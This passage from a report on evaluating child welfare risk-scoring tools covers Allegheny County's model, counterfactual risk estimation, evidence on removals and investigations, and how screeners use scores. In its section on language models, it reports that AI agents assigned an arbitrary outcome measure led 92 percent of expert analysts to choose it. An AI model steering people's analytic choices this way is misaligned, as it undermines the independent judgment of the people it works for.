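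The 2019 report avoided this problem by counting visits after the referral. It compared children who met the high-risk protocol with everyone else. The table shows odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the two groups.

| Visit after the referral | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abuse injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
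| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The association with abuse injuries is much weaker here than in the JAMA Pediatrics study, probably largely because the protocol covers about a quarter of referrals and the comparison group includes medium-risk children as well as the safest. The comparison here is more useful to an agency because the protocol is what prompts screeners to act.

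The placebo result is also less reassuring than the county suggests. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services saw no strong correlation between the scores and cancer. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the cancer odds ratio among all children runs from 0.95 to 1.61, which includes the odds ratio for abuse injuries. Among children who were not Black, the cancer odds ratio of 1.68 was statistically significant and slightly higher than the ratio for abuse injuries. This may be due to chance, because cancer is rare and the county tested many associations. It may also mean that high-scoring children in this group were more likely to use this hospital, which would also explain part of their excess injuries.

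In the 2019 report, researchers also compared the scores with deaths and near-deaths that occurred more than 50 days after the referral. Each additional point on the 20-point scale was associated with about 0.07 more of these events per 1,000 children, or about 1.4 per 1,000 over the whole scale. The link is statistically clear, but it is nearly useless for predicting whether a death or near-death will occur in any one family.

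### What hospital records miss

Only about a quarter of the 64,371 referred children in the 2017 analysis were matched to a visit at the hospital. The others may not have needed a visit, may have gone elsewhere, or may have had details that the linkage failed to match. The researchers also dropped 19 percent of the hospital's records because those records lacked a diagnosis or an admission time.

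A hospital visit counts as an abuse injury only if someone there suspects abuse and records it. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) covers 260,294 admissions in England of children under five with a fracture or a head or neck injury. Only 3.2 percent had a code related to maltreatment, and nobody knows how many of the rest should have had one. Hospitals also differ in how they look for abuse. *Recognition of child maltreatment in emergency departments in Europe* reports that 28.6 percent of the departments surveyed used a screening tool, and that almost half of those used it only when staff already suspected maltreatment.

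If doctors suspect abuse more readily in poor families, or in families already known to the agency, hospital records of abuse will share some of the agency's bias. A count of injuries from any cause doesn't depend on doctors' suspicions, but it includes many ordinary accidents. An evaluation should therefore report both measures, as the JAMA Pediatrics study did.

Injury records are least informative about neglect, which accounts for most of the referrals Allegheny's screeners decide on. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants* found that 70 percent of infants whom doctors diagnosed as maltreated had no documented injury before the diagnosis. A child who is always hungry and unwashed may never appear in an injury count. Hospital data are still the best outside check, and a randomized trial in Larimer County, Colorado, also used them to measure harm. An agency could add other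 outside records, such as school attendance, to cover some of what hospitals miss.

### Risk scores and children who do not go home

Moon and colleagues tested risk scores against an outcome much later in a case, whether children went back to their parents when the family left an agency's services. The scores came from two common questionnaires, one in which parents rate their own attitudes to raising children and one in which caseworkers rate how the family is functioning. Parents and caseworkers normally fill them in when the family enters the service and again when it leaves. The family was reunified in more than 80 percent of cases.

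Moon and colleagues trained six models on the scores alone, and four of them predicted reunification for every family. The more accurate of the other two was the model discussed earlier, which was right in 86.4 percent of cases but identified only about one in six of the families who were not reunified. They conclude that the scores could not predict what happened to these children, even with ratings from just before the family left.

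A model that used topics from caseworkers' notes instead of scores identified 35.7 percent of the families who were not reunified, probably five of 14, but its overall accuracy was only 70.2 percent. That is too few families to be certain that the scores fail or that the notes work better.

The outcome was also imprecise, because the researchers counted a family as not reunified even if caseworkers were still working toward reunification while preparing another plan. Legal deadlines also affect whether families reunify. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* that federal law generally requires states to move toward ending parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care. A family can therefore fail to reunify partly because a service had a long waiting list.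 In their study of caseworkers' notes, Saxena and colleagues also found that the child welfare system itself adds to the risks families face.

Parents and caseworkers also had a reason to give favorable ratings, since both usually wanted the child to go home. The results are a good reason to check these questionnaires before using them in a model, but they are weak evidence against Allegheny's tool, which uses administrative records instead of questionnaires and predicts a different decision.

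### Asking a language model to build the model

Analysts increasingly use large language models to write their code, and may let them decide what a risk model should estimate. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for a risk model, giving them a description of a child abuse hotline and ten rows of synthetic records based on Allegheny's. The right target was the chance that someone would refer a child again within six months if the agency screened out the current referral. Code that simply learned from all past referrals would miss this target, because investigations and services had changed some of the outcomes. An acceptable solution was to train only on screened-out referrals.

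When given no hint, the six models tested in August 2026 wrote code with the right target in none of 169 responses. Five newer models did so in 34 of 150 responses, and 31 of those 34 came from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. In another 86 responses, the newer models described the problem but wrote code that did not solve it. Of these, 63 warned that the code did not estimate what would happen without intervention. An analyst would have had to read the explanation, not just run the code, to learn of the problem.

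Once the request plainly described how screening affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, virtually all of the newer models' child welfare responses had the right target, compared with 51 percent of the older models' responses. When the request spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, both groups reached at least 99 percent.

Zhang and Coston supplied re-referral as the outcome, so their study did not test whether language models can choose between re-referral, removal and injury. Allegheny had abandoned re-referral as a poor sign of serious harm, so code could pass their test and still predict custody disputes. They also cite an Anthropic study in which researchers randomly assigned AI agents an outcome measure to favor, and 92 percent of the expert analysts working with the agents chose that measure. An agency would be wise to choose its outcome,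 and write down why, before anyone asks a language model for code.

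## Allowing for the effects of the agency's own decisions

The agency's own decisions help to produce the outcomes in its records. An investigation can lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened, or prevent an injury. Analysts can easily overlook this and treat every past referral alike, as the language models that Zhang and Coston tested did, because the records look complete. Every referral has an outcome, even if it is only "no removal".

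### Missing removals and prevented harm

A removal rarely happens unless someone investigates the family, so the data will usually show no removal for referrals that screeners close. Suppose screeners in the hypothetical county closed 600 of the 2,200 flagged referrals, and none of the 600 led to a removal. All 300 correct flags came from the 1,600 families the county investigated, so precision was 19 percent among those families, compared with 14 percent across all flagged referrals. The records don't show whether the other 600 flags were right. If those families resembled the investigated ones, investigating them would have led to about 113 more removals. If screeners closed the referrals because the callers described something trivial, there might have been hardly any.

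A closed referral is weak evidence that a child is safe. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied California children whose maltreatment an agency first confirmed between 2014 and 2019. Most of these children had an earlier report that was not investigated.

Allegheny's removal model was trained only on referrals that the county had screened in, so its training did not count closed referrals as safe. But the county runs the model on every call, including the kinds that screeners have nearly always closed, and the training data included few of those.

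Records of harm, such as injuries, err in the opposite direction. Take 1,000 families who each have a 40 percent chance of later harm to a child if the agency leaves them alone (an unrealistically high figure that keeps the sums easy). The agency investigates 800 of them, and the help that follows halves their risk to 20 percent. It closes the other 200 referrals. The number of families in which harm occurs is then:

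800 × 0.20 + 200 × 0.40 = 160 + 80 = 240

That is 24 percent of the 1,000. A model that gave every family a 40 percent chance was right about what would happen without help, but its predictions would look far too high in a calibration check.

If the developers retrain the model on these records, it will estimate these families' risk at 24 percent. Suppose another group of families has a 30 percent risk and the agency almost never investigates them. The retrained model will rank this group higher, although the first group would be in more danger without help. If the agency follows the new ranking and stops investigating the first group, harm in those families will rise back to 40 percent. The more an agency has helped a type of family, the more a model trained this way will understate that family's need for help.

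### Estimating the risk if nobody investigates

A screener wants to know what will probably happen to a family if the county closes the call. A model trained on all past referrals estimates what happened to similar families under whatever decisions the county used to make. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose predicting counterfactual risk instead, meaning the chance of harm if the agency took a stated action. Let *Y*⁰ be the outcome if the county screens a family out, *Y*¹ the outcome if it screens the family in, and *X* the family's records. The target is then:

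counterfactual risk without investigation = chance that *Y*⁰ is harmful, given *X*

The difficulty is that each referral reveals only one of the two outcomes. For every family the county investigated, *Y*⁰ is missing.

Coston and colleagues used data on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny's hotline, with over 1,000 pieces of information about each, including the allegations, workers' ratings of risk and danger, and county records on everyone involved. The outcome was a new referral within six months. The county has since dropped re-referral as a target, but using it as the outcome makes *Y*⁰ observable for closed referrals, which would not be possible with removal.

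They used the same technique to train a standard model on all the calls and a counterfactual model on only the calls that screeners had closed. Both models then scored every call. In a separate simulation, giving the standard model the past screening decision as an extra input did not fix the problem.

Learning from screened-out calls requires that investigating one family not change what happens to another, which is roughly true. It also requires that every type of family had some chance of being screened out. Allegheny's Child Protective Services referrals fail this second condition because the county must investigate them. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases in which the decision is nearly certain, arguing that nobody needs a score for them.

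The remaining assumption, that the records contain everything that affects both the screener's decision and the family's risk, is much harder to accept. Suppose two families have identical files, but the screener hears a man shouting in the background of one call, so she sends an investigator to that family and closes the other call. The family that wasn't visited is then a poor guide to what would have happened to the other without a visit. Coston and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable because the data include most of the information screeners use. The workers' own ratings of danger help, since a screener alarmed by the shouting would probably give a higher one. But no test on these data can confirm that the ratings capture enough.

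### Testing against outcomes nobody saw

An analyst can build the right model and still reject it by testing it badly. Comparing its scores with what happened penalizes it for every family that the agency helped, as in the example of the 1,000 families. Testing it only on closed referrals avoids that problem but covers an unrepresentative group. Families with a history of abuse are more likely to be investigated, and so less likely to be in that group, and their longer files may make their risk easier or harder to predict.

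Coston and colleagues use doubly robust estimation, which combines two supporting models. One predicts harm if a call is not investigated, and the other predicts how likely screeners were to close the call. Neither has to be the model the agency is testing.

Suppose the harm model wrongly gives each of the 1,000 families in the earlier example a 30 percent chance of harm, or 300 cases in total. Among the 200 families that the agency left alone, the model predicts 60 cases, but 80 occurred, a shortfall of 20. Because the agency left only one family in five alone, each of the 200 represents five families. The analyst therefore multiplies the shortfall by five and adds the resulting 100 cases to the original 300. The corrected total is 400 cases, or 40 percent, which is the true risk without investigation.

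If the harm model is right but the analyst wrongly believes that the agency closed two calls in five, each closed call represents only 2.5 families. The total is again 400, because the model predicts 80 cases of harm among the 200 families and 80 occurred, so there is no shortfall to multiply by 2.5. In a large enough sample, the method gives the right answer if either supporting model is right. If both are wrong in these ways, the total is 300 + 2.5 × 20 = 350.

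In general, the estimate for any group of families is:

average of [ *m* + *c* × (*y* − *m*) / *q* ]

where *m* is the predicted chance of harm without an investigation, *y* is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not, *q* is the estimated chance that screeners would close the call, and *c* is 1 if they did close it and 0 if they did not. Averaging over the flagged families gives the model's counterfactual precision. Dividing the sum for flagged families by the sum for all families gives its counterfactual sensitivity.

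The calculation cannot correct for information missing from the records. Suppose the agency investigated the 800 families because the callers sounded frightened, but nobody recorded that reason. Without help, the 800 might have had a 50 percent risk and the other 200 only 20 percent, for a true average of 44 percent. An analyst who had only the records would assume that the 200 were typical and put everyone's risk at 20 percent.

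Coston and colleagues first tried the method on 100,000 artificial cases, for which they knew the outcome both with and without intervention. Without intervention, 40 percent would have had the bad outcome, but because intervention was very effective, only 17 percent did. The standard model looked better on the usual test, although the counterfactual model was in fact better. The doubly robust results came closest to the truth.

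On the Allegheny calls, the choice of test again changed which model looked better. The standard model did better when tested against recorded outcomes. The two models did about equally well on closed calls. With doubly robust estimation, the counterfactual model ranked families better and was better calibrated, while the standard model underestimated the risk.

Because nobody knows the true answers for real families, Coston and colleagues also compared the scores with workers' later decisions. Screeners were sending about half of calls for investigation. If they had instead investigated the half that scored highest on the standard model, they would have closed nearly 50 percent of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home. With the counterfactual model, they would have closed 27 percent. The standard model predicted placement slightly worse than guessing, with an AUC of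 0.48, while the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62.

Both of these models predicted re-referral, whereas Allegheny's tool predicts removal directly, so the 0.48 does not show how accurate that tool is. A child in foster care is probably less likely to be referred again within six months, which would help to explain why the standard model gave such children low scores. An AUC of 0.62 is also modest. The comparison is better evidence that an ordinary test can lead evaluators to pick the wrong model than that counterfactual training would greatly improve a tool like Allegheny's.

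Another approach uses differences between screeners instead of complete records. If a screener received cases at random and closed every one, the outcomes for those children would show how often maltreatment occurs without intervention among all reported families (Heath, 2023). No such screener exists, but a researcher can compare workers who intervene often with those who rarely do, and extrapolate to one who never does. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) uses random assignment to both screeners and investigators to study more than 200,000 allegations. The method estimates averages for large groups and cannot score an individual family. An agency could still use it to check whether a model's average prediction for a group is about right, provided that the agency actually assigns cases at random.

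### Risk and benefit

Even a perfect estimate of what will happen without an investigation doesn't show how much an investigation would help. Suppose investigating one group of families cuts their risk of harm from 40 to 38 percent, and investigating another cuts it from 15 to 5 percent. A hundred investigations would prevent two cases of harm in the first group and ten in the second. An agency that ranks families by risk will choose the first group and prevent a fifth as many cases as it would by choosing the second.

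The quantity to rank by, if the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible, is:

benefit = risk without an investigation − risk with one

Ranking families by how much they would benefit from help may give a different order from ranking them by risk. A family with a long case file may already have had every service the agency offers, while a young mother who has never been reported may need only a referral to a clinic. Social workers in Grimon and Mills's study seem to have considered benefit as well as risk.

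Risk is a fair guide to which families benefit most more often than the example suggests. If an investigation reduces every family's risk by the same proportion, the families at highest risk benefit most. Halving a 40 percent risk prevents 20 cases per hundred families, and halving a 15 percent risk prevents 7.5. The higher-risk group here would still benefit more from a less effective investigation, provided the percentage reduction in its risk was more than 0.375 (15/40) times that in the lower-risk group. The order reversed in the earlier example because the investigation removed only 5 percent of the higher risk and two-thirds of the lower one.

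Agencies also have a duty to respond when a child may be in immediate danger, whether or not anyone has shown that their response works. Coston and colleagues give this duty as the reason child welfare agencies look for the families at greatest risk. They suggest that an agency that wants to find the families who would benefit most from help should test how well a model ranks families by benefit, and they note that doubly robust methods can be adapted for this.

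But benefit is much harder to measure than risk. A randomized trial would need roughly 140 families with an investigation and 140 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in risk from 15 to 5 percent. It would need about 9,300 of each to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 38 percent. Few agencies could estimate benefits separately for many types of family, so most will have to rank by risk and use outside evidence to judge where intervention helps.

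### What removal does to children

Comparing children in foster care with other children is a poor way to learn what removal does, because removed children usually come from more dangerous homes. Most of the better studies exploit the fact that some investigators are stricter than others. Where an office gives each new case to whoever is next on a list, strict and lenient investigators see similar families, and the effect of removal is:

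(average outcome with strict investigators − average outcome with lenient ones) / (strict investigators' removal rate − lenient ones' removal rate)

For example, suppose strict investigators remove 5 percent of children and lenient ones 1 percent, about the spread in Michigan. If each group sees 10,000 children, the strict investigators remove 400 more. If 50 fewer of the children they saw have another maltreatment allegation, dividing 50 by the 400 extra removals gives an estimate that removal lowers the chance of another allegation by 12.5 percentage points for those children. A small change in the 50 would change the estimate a lot, so these studies need many cases and still have wide margins of error.

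The result applies to children on the margin, whom a strict investigator would remove and a lenient one would leave at home. It does not cover children in such obvious danger that every investigator would remove them, or children whom no investigator would remove. It also holds only if investigators affect children solely through the removal decision, which is doubtful if a strict investigator is also quicker to call the police or arrange treatment for the parents.

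*Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle, 2007) applied this design in Illinois, *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) in Michigan, and *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes* (Bald, Chyn and colleagues, 2019) in Rhode Island. *Surviving Childhood* (Helénsdotter, 2025) instead compared strict and lenient judges in Sweden. Test scores in the table are in standard deviations (SD), and "points" are percentage points.

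| Study | Children | Estimated effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle | Illinois, first investigated 1990–2001, mostly aged 5 to 15, in families with public health insurance | Juvenile court cases up 35 points (average 17%); teenage births up 29 points (average 35%); later earnings down $1,296 a quarter (average $1,044) |
| Gross and Baron | Michigan, investigated 2008–2016, in grades 1 to 11 | Later maltreatment allegations down 13.2 points (from 25.5%); math scores up 0.36 SD |
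| Bald and colleagues | Rhode Island, investigated 2000–2015 before age six, with substantiated allegations | Girls' test scores up 1.33 SD and grade repetition down 22.8 points; no detectable effect on boys |
| Helénsdotter | Sweden, 2001–2019, court cases over removal without the family's consent | Deaths by the year the child turns 19 up 6.8 points (from 1.8%) |

Several of these estimates are too large to take at face value. Doyle's estimated loss of earnings exceeds what the average young person in the study earned. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on juvenile court cases runs from about 8 to 62 percentage points, and the interval for teenage births includes zero. Doyle urges caution about the size of the effects and concludes only that large benefits from removal were unlikely for these children. The Rhode Island estimate, a gain of 1.33 standard deviations, would move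 a girl from the middle of her year group to about the top tenth. The increase in math scores in Michigan was significant only at the 10 percent level.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between Illinois and Michigan, because Gross and Baron could statistically rule out harm as large as Doyle had found. The choice of outcome does not explain it either, because the two states' results also differ on adult crime. Doyle's *Child Protection and Adult Crime* (2007) found that school-age children on the margin of placement in Illinois had lower adult arrest rates if they stayed at home, while Baron and Gross's *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (2022) found that placement in Michigan substantially reduced adult arrests and convictions.

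Gross and Baron think the most likely reason is that foster care in Illinois was worse. Children there stayed in care longer than in any other state, about four years on average, and moved between foster homes more often than in all but two states. Children in Michigan stayed in care for about 19 months. During that time they did no better than similar children who stayed at home. Their gains appeared three to five years after placement, when most were back with their parents. Gross and Baron infer that social workers had helped the parents improve by giving them services such as drug treatment and parenting classes. If so, the Michigan result shows the value of removal combined with those services, and similar help without removal might have achieved some of the same gains.

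The Rhode Island study concerns younger children, for whom a change of home may matter more. Bald and colleagues also studied children aged six and over and found no statistically significant effects in that group. A weakness of their sample is that it includes only substantiated cases. The investigator who decides on removal also decides whether to substantiate, so strict and lenient investigators may no longer have similar families once the unsubstantiated cases are excluded. When Gross and Baron restricted their data to substantiated cases, their estimated effects shrank considerably. In a limited sample of unsubstantiated cases, Bald and colleagues found no significant link between how often investigators substantiated cases and how often they removed children.

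In Sweden, by contrast, the local authority had already decided that the child should leave home by the time a case reached a judge, and judges approved nearly nine in ten removals. Helénsdotter's marginal children are therefore the doubtful cases among the children social workers wanted to remove. About half of the children in the sample had engaged in destructive behavior, such as crime, and half spent time in a group home or secure institution within six months. The judge made only one decision and had little contact with the family, so the result is less likely to reflect other help or harm from the judge.

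Most of the additional deaths were suicides while the children were still in care. Helénsdotter read the authorities' case notes and investigations of the deaths, and found that poor care, including interrupted psychiatric treatment and inadequate supervision, had contributed to over half of them. Removal also led to fewer planned psychiatric appointments and more psychiatric hospital stays. This is strong evidence about troubled teenagers in Swedish care, but it doesn't show how removal would affect neglected toddlers placed with relatives in the United States.

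These findings matter for any model trained to predict removals, because the training data count every removal as a case to flag, including removals that left a child worse off. One of Doyle's comparisons comes close to testing whether a high predicted likelihood of removal identifies the children who benefit from it. Doyle estimated each child's likelihood of placement from the allegation, neighborhood and other characteristics, then split the sample in half. Among children with a below-average likelihood, removal raised juvenile court cases by 70 points. Among those with a higher likelihood, the increase was 17 points and could have been due to chance. This result supports using predicted removal as a guide, but the loss of employment was concentrated among the children with the higher likelihood, and all of these estimates are imprecise.

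### What investigations do

More than a third of American children are the subject of a child welfare investigation by age 18, and most of them never enter foster care, so the effects of investigation should be studied separately from those of foster care.

In *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025) studied a rule that by default sent referrals above a threshold to investigation, much like Allegheny's high-risk protocol. Families just above and just below such a threshold should be nearly identical, except that the agency investigates more of those above it. A sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is therefore probably an effect of the investigations. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

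In the two months after the referral, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive health care. The effects were similar across sex, race and age. They seemed to come from the investigation itself rather than from removals or the jailing of a parent, which also became more likely.

Parents under investigation might avoid doctors for fear of a further report, which would reduce recorded injuries without making children safer. The increase in preventive care makes that explanation less likely. But two months is a short time, and a parent's imprisonment could protect a child or deprive the family of income for much longer.

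For an agency choosing a threshold, this study is more useful than any of the removal studies because it measures the effect of the decision that screeners make. Its result applies to families near the threshold who were investigated only because of the default. The drop in injuries is a reason to keep such a threshold, or perhaps to try a slightly lower one. The study does not estimate the benefit for families with much lower scores, for whom an investigation may prevent less harm while causing just as much.

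## Checking how workers use the score

The net benefit of a screening rule is calculated as if screeners investigate every family it flags and no others. In practice, screeners investigate some families the rule doesn't flag and screen out some that it does, and agencies want them to use their judgment this way. Allegheny County's human services department says screeners always have discretion over how to use the score (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The accuracy of the decisions therefore depends on which recommendations screeners reject as well as on the model.

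Suppose screeners in the hypothetical county close 600 of the 2,200 flagged referrals and investigate 1,000 of the 7,800 unflagged ones. For simplicity, assume the 500 families that later have a child removed are the ones that needed an investigation.

| What screeners do | Investigations | Families in need found | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every flag | 2,200 | 300 | 60% | 13.6% |
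| Depart from the flags using good information | 2,600 | 360 | 72% | 13.8% |
| Depart from the flags at random | 2,600 | 244 | 49% | 9.4% |

In the second row, 20 of the 600 referrals that screeners closed needed an investigation, as did 80 of the 1,000 they added. In the third row, 82 of the closed referrals and 26 of the added ones needed an investigation. The model and its AUC are the same in every row, but the screeners make the system better in the second row and worse in the third.

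### Four measures

An evaluation should measure four things:

- **Uptake:** how often workers look at the score when it is available.
- **Influence:** how often the score changes a decision.
- **Override rate:** how often workers reject a recommendation.
- **Override quality:** how the overridden cases turn out, compared with similar cases in which workers followed the recommendation.

The override rate is the easiest measure to calculate, but it is also the most easily misread. Screeners reject 27 percent of the flags in each of the last two rows of the table, yet their overrides help in one row and do harm in the other.

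A low override rate doesn't show that the score influences workers, because they may have reached the same decisions without it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied screening decisions in Allegheny before and after the tool's launch. Screeners investigated 58 percent of the referrals that belonged in the high-risk group before they could see a score and 71 percent after the launch, an increase of 13 percentage points. The share of all referrals they investigated stayed at about 45 percent.

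Influence is the hardest of the four to measure because a worker normally makes only one decision about each referral. An agency can ask workers to record a provisional decision before they see the score, or compare similar referrals with and without a score.

### The morning and afternoon study

One western county created such a comparison by accident, because its computer system could display the score at morning screening meetings but not at afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child on one referral.

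At each meeting, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to discuss up to four referrals. They could close a referral, send it for an informal assessment or order a formal investigation. The county launched the tool in December 2021 and encouraged, but did not require, supervisors to consult it. Teams used the score 4,424 times in the linked records from after the launch. If all of these uses were at morning meetings, uptake there was about 75 percent.

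Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score reduced investigations of low-risk families, had no effect on investigations of higher-risk ones and lost its influence over time. The figures below show the change, in percentage points, in the share of referrals that teams screened in. They are calculated by adding up the coefficients in the paper's regressions. The adjusted figures control for the supervisor, the date, the allegation and other details.

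| Model's risk category | Score used, unadjusted | Score used, adjusted | Score available, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | −0.9 | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| Low | −14.1 | −9.1 | −4.0 |
| Medium | −14.7 | −8.6 | −2.2 |
| High | −0.9 | −4.2 | +4.8 |
| Very high | +2.5 | −1.7 | +1.6 |

The two columns on use cover only 6,845 records and fit the paper's conclusion fairly well. But supervisors may have chosen to consult the score for unusual cases, so the column on availability, which covers 22,792 records, is a better guide to the tool's effect. It shows a drop of about four points for low-risk referrals and a rise of about five for high-risk ones. The difference between the high and very low categories is statistically clear, so the claim that the score had no effect on higher-risk families is doubtful.

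The paper also reports that the score moved lower-risk families from formal investigations to informal assessments. Before adjustment, when teams used the score for low-risk referrals, the rate of formal investigations was 16 percentage points lower and the rate of informal assessments was two points higher. After full adjustment, the rate of formal investigations was only about one point lower, and the rate of informal assessments was about eight points lower. If the adjusted figures are right, teams mostly closed referrals they would otherwise have sent for an informal assessment.

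All of these estimates depend on whether morning and afternoon meetings were otherwise alike. After the launch, the average risk score was 11 at both. But morning teams screened in 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, the opposite of what one would expect if the score mainly reduced investigations. Morning teams may have been more willing to investigate all along, or the calls they discussed may have been more serious in ways the score didn't capture.

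A difference-in-differences design can deal with a gap of this kind if it would have stayed constant without the tool:

effect = (morning rate after − morning rate before) − (afternoon rate after − afternoon rate before)

Suppose the afternoon screen-in rate was 37 percent both before and after the launch. If the morning rate was 52 percent before the launch, the score lowered it by four points. If it was 45 percent, the score raised it by three. Haim and Vaithianathan present this design as their method, but they later acknowledge that unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon meetings before the launch. They argue that the launch would not have changed when people report their concerns, which may be true of the mix of calls but doesn't explain the 11-point gap in decisions. Comparing meetings led by the same supervisor helps, but it can't replace the missing baseline,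 so the effect sizes are only suggestive.

The evidence that the effects faded is even weaker, because the paper places them mainly in the early months but gives no estimates for separate periods. Uptake rose over time, so a county that monitored only uptake would have thought the tool was becoming more effective. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers may have learned from the score how to assess risk without it, or learned to disregard it, or that its predictions may have become less accurate. An agency could test the first explanation by hiding the score for a random sample of referrals. If that explanation is right, workers' decisions on those referrals would match the score as closely as their decisions on the others.

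The pattern may also differ between agencies. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors saw the score during investigations. The supervisors acted more often on the children at highest risk and changed little for the others.

### What caseworkers said about the scores

Recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, help explain why a score may change few decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 screening meetings covering 207 referrals. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Those teams were supposed to discuss the referral first, then look at the score and take it into account in their final decision.

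Caseworkers noted when a very high or very low score matched their view, then moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. The screen also showed the predicted share of children at each score who would enter foster care, from less than 5 percent for scores below 9 to 35 percent for a score of 20. Nobody in the transcripts discussed those percentages, although a team could have used them to set a threshold.

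When the score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the score. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed that a family would score 8, learned that the score was 15 and said, "I'm gonna stick with 8." Caseworkers argued that the model gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, and that it lacked details a person would know. Some of these objections were sound. For example, the model could not take account of an injury described in that day's call, and several families with high scores were already getting help. Caseworkers also wrongly assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but this model didn't use them.

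Eiermann and colleagues never saw a caseworker question a score that matched the team's own judgment. A team that looks for faults only in scores it disagrees with will find reasons to keep its first decision, whether or not it was right.

High scores changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the family. Across the transcripts, scores were not significantly associated with screening decisions, but the margin of error is wide enough that the odds of an investigation could be nearly twice as high for a family scoring 15 as for one scoring 5.

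The lack of an association is also a poor measure of the score's influence, which is how much it changed caseworkers' first impressions. It partly reflects how far those impressions differed from the model's predictions to begin with. The two reversals are more direct evidence, though caseworkers may have changed their minds in other cases without saying so. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, the tool was new, and the county has since updated the model.

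### When the tool displayed the wrong score

Between August 2016 and December 2017, a fault in Allegheny's tool caused some database queries to return zeros instead of the correct information, so the score on the screen was sometimes too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen. They excluded calls the county was legally required to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

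Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the rest. These choices seem sensible, because more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Screeners also investigated 66 percent of all referrals with the high-risk flag, but only 57 percent of those flagged by mistake.

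These figures show that screeners didn't follow the score blindly, but not that anyone noticed the fault. Screeners could still hear the caller's account and look up the correct family history, so they may have reached their decisions much as they had before the tool existed. This was a fairly easy test, because the information missing from the score was available elsewhere on their computers. If the underlying records had been wrong, screeners would have had much less information to rely on.

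Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reanalyzed the episode and found that the errors were not random. Families whose displayed scores were too low seem to have been in more danger than other families with the same correct score. Their odds of being investigated were about 1.7 times as high and, among those investigated, the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened were about 2.8 times as high. Screeners had evidently responded to signs of danger that even the correct score missed.

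The reanalysis is less reassuring about mistaken high-risk flags, which screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject. A mistaken flag raised the odds of investigation to about 2.4 times those for families with the same correct score and no flag. This is a better comparison than the one between the 57 percent figure and the 66 percent for all flags, which looks reassuring. The families with mistaken flags were also less likely to receive services afterwards. Only 41 referrals had mistaken flags, so Fogliato and colleagues treat this as a hint of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it.

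The screeners in this episode had also learned to make decisions without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline workers, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior staff who had done the job before the tool arrived. Senior workers were also much more likely than less experienced workers to screen in referrals that had the same score and similar characteristics. The comparison doesn't show which group made better decisions. But an agency may lose some of its protection against a faulty score as senior staff leave, so it should repeat its checks on overrides when its workforce changes.

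### When the model and the worker have different aims

A worker may override the score without disagreeing with the prediction. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) used contextual inquiry, observing Allegheny's screeners at work and asking them about what they were doing. How much screeners relied on the score depended partly on what they knew about the family, how they rated the tool's abilities against their own, pressure from the organization, and their awareness that the model was predicting something other than what they were trying to decide. As Saxena and colleagues summarize the study, screeners gave more weight to the family's circumstances than to the predicted risk.

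Suppose a school calls because a child keeps missing homework, and the family's long history gives it a score of 19. The screener may accept that the child has a high chance of entering foster care within two years, but still close the referral because they see nothing in the call to investigate. If a court removes the child 20 months later after an unrelated incident, the closed referral will appear as a mistake in the agency's data. Haim and Vaithianathan note that the legal test for screening concerns the current allegation, which their county's model leaves out by design.

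Organizational pressure can distort the data in the other direction. One team in Douglas County worried that, because of the score, a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a referral. If such teams change their decisions to avoid an argument, the override rate will fall without anyone becoming more confident in the model.

### Are overrides knowledge or error?

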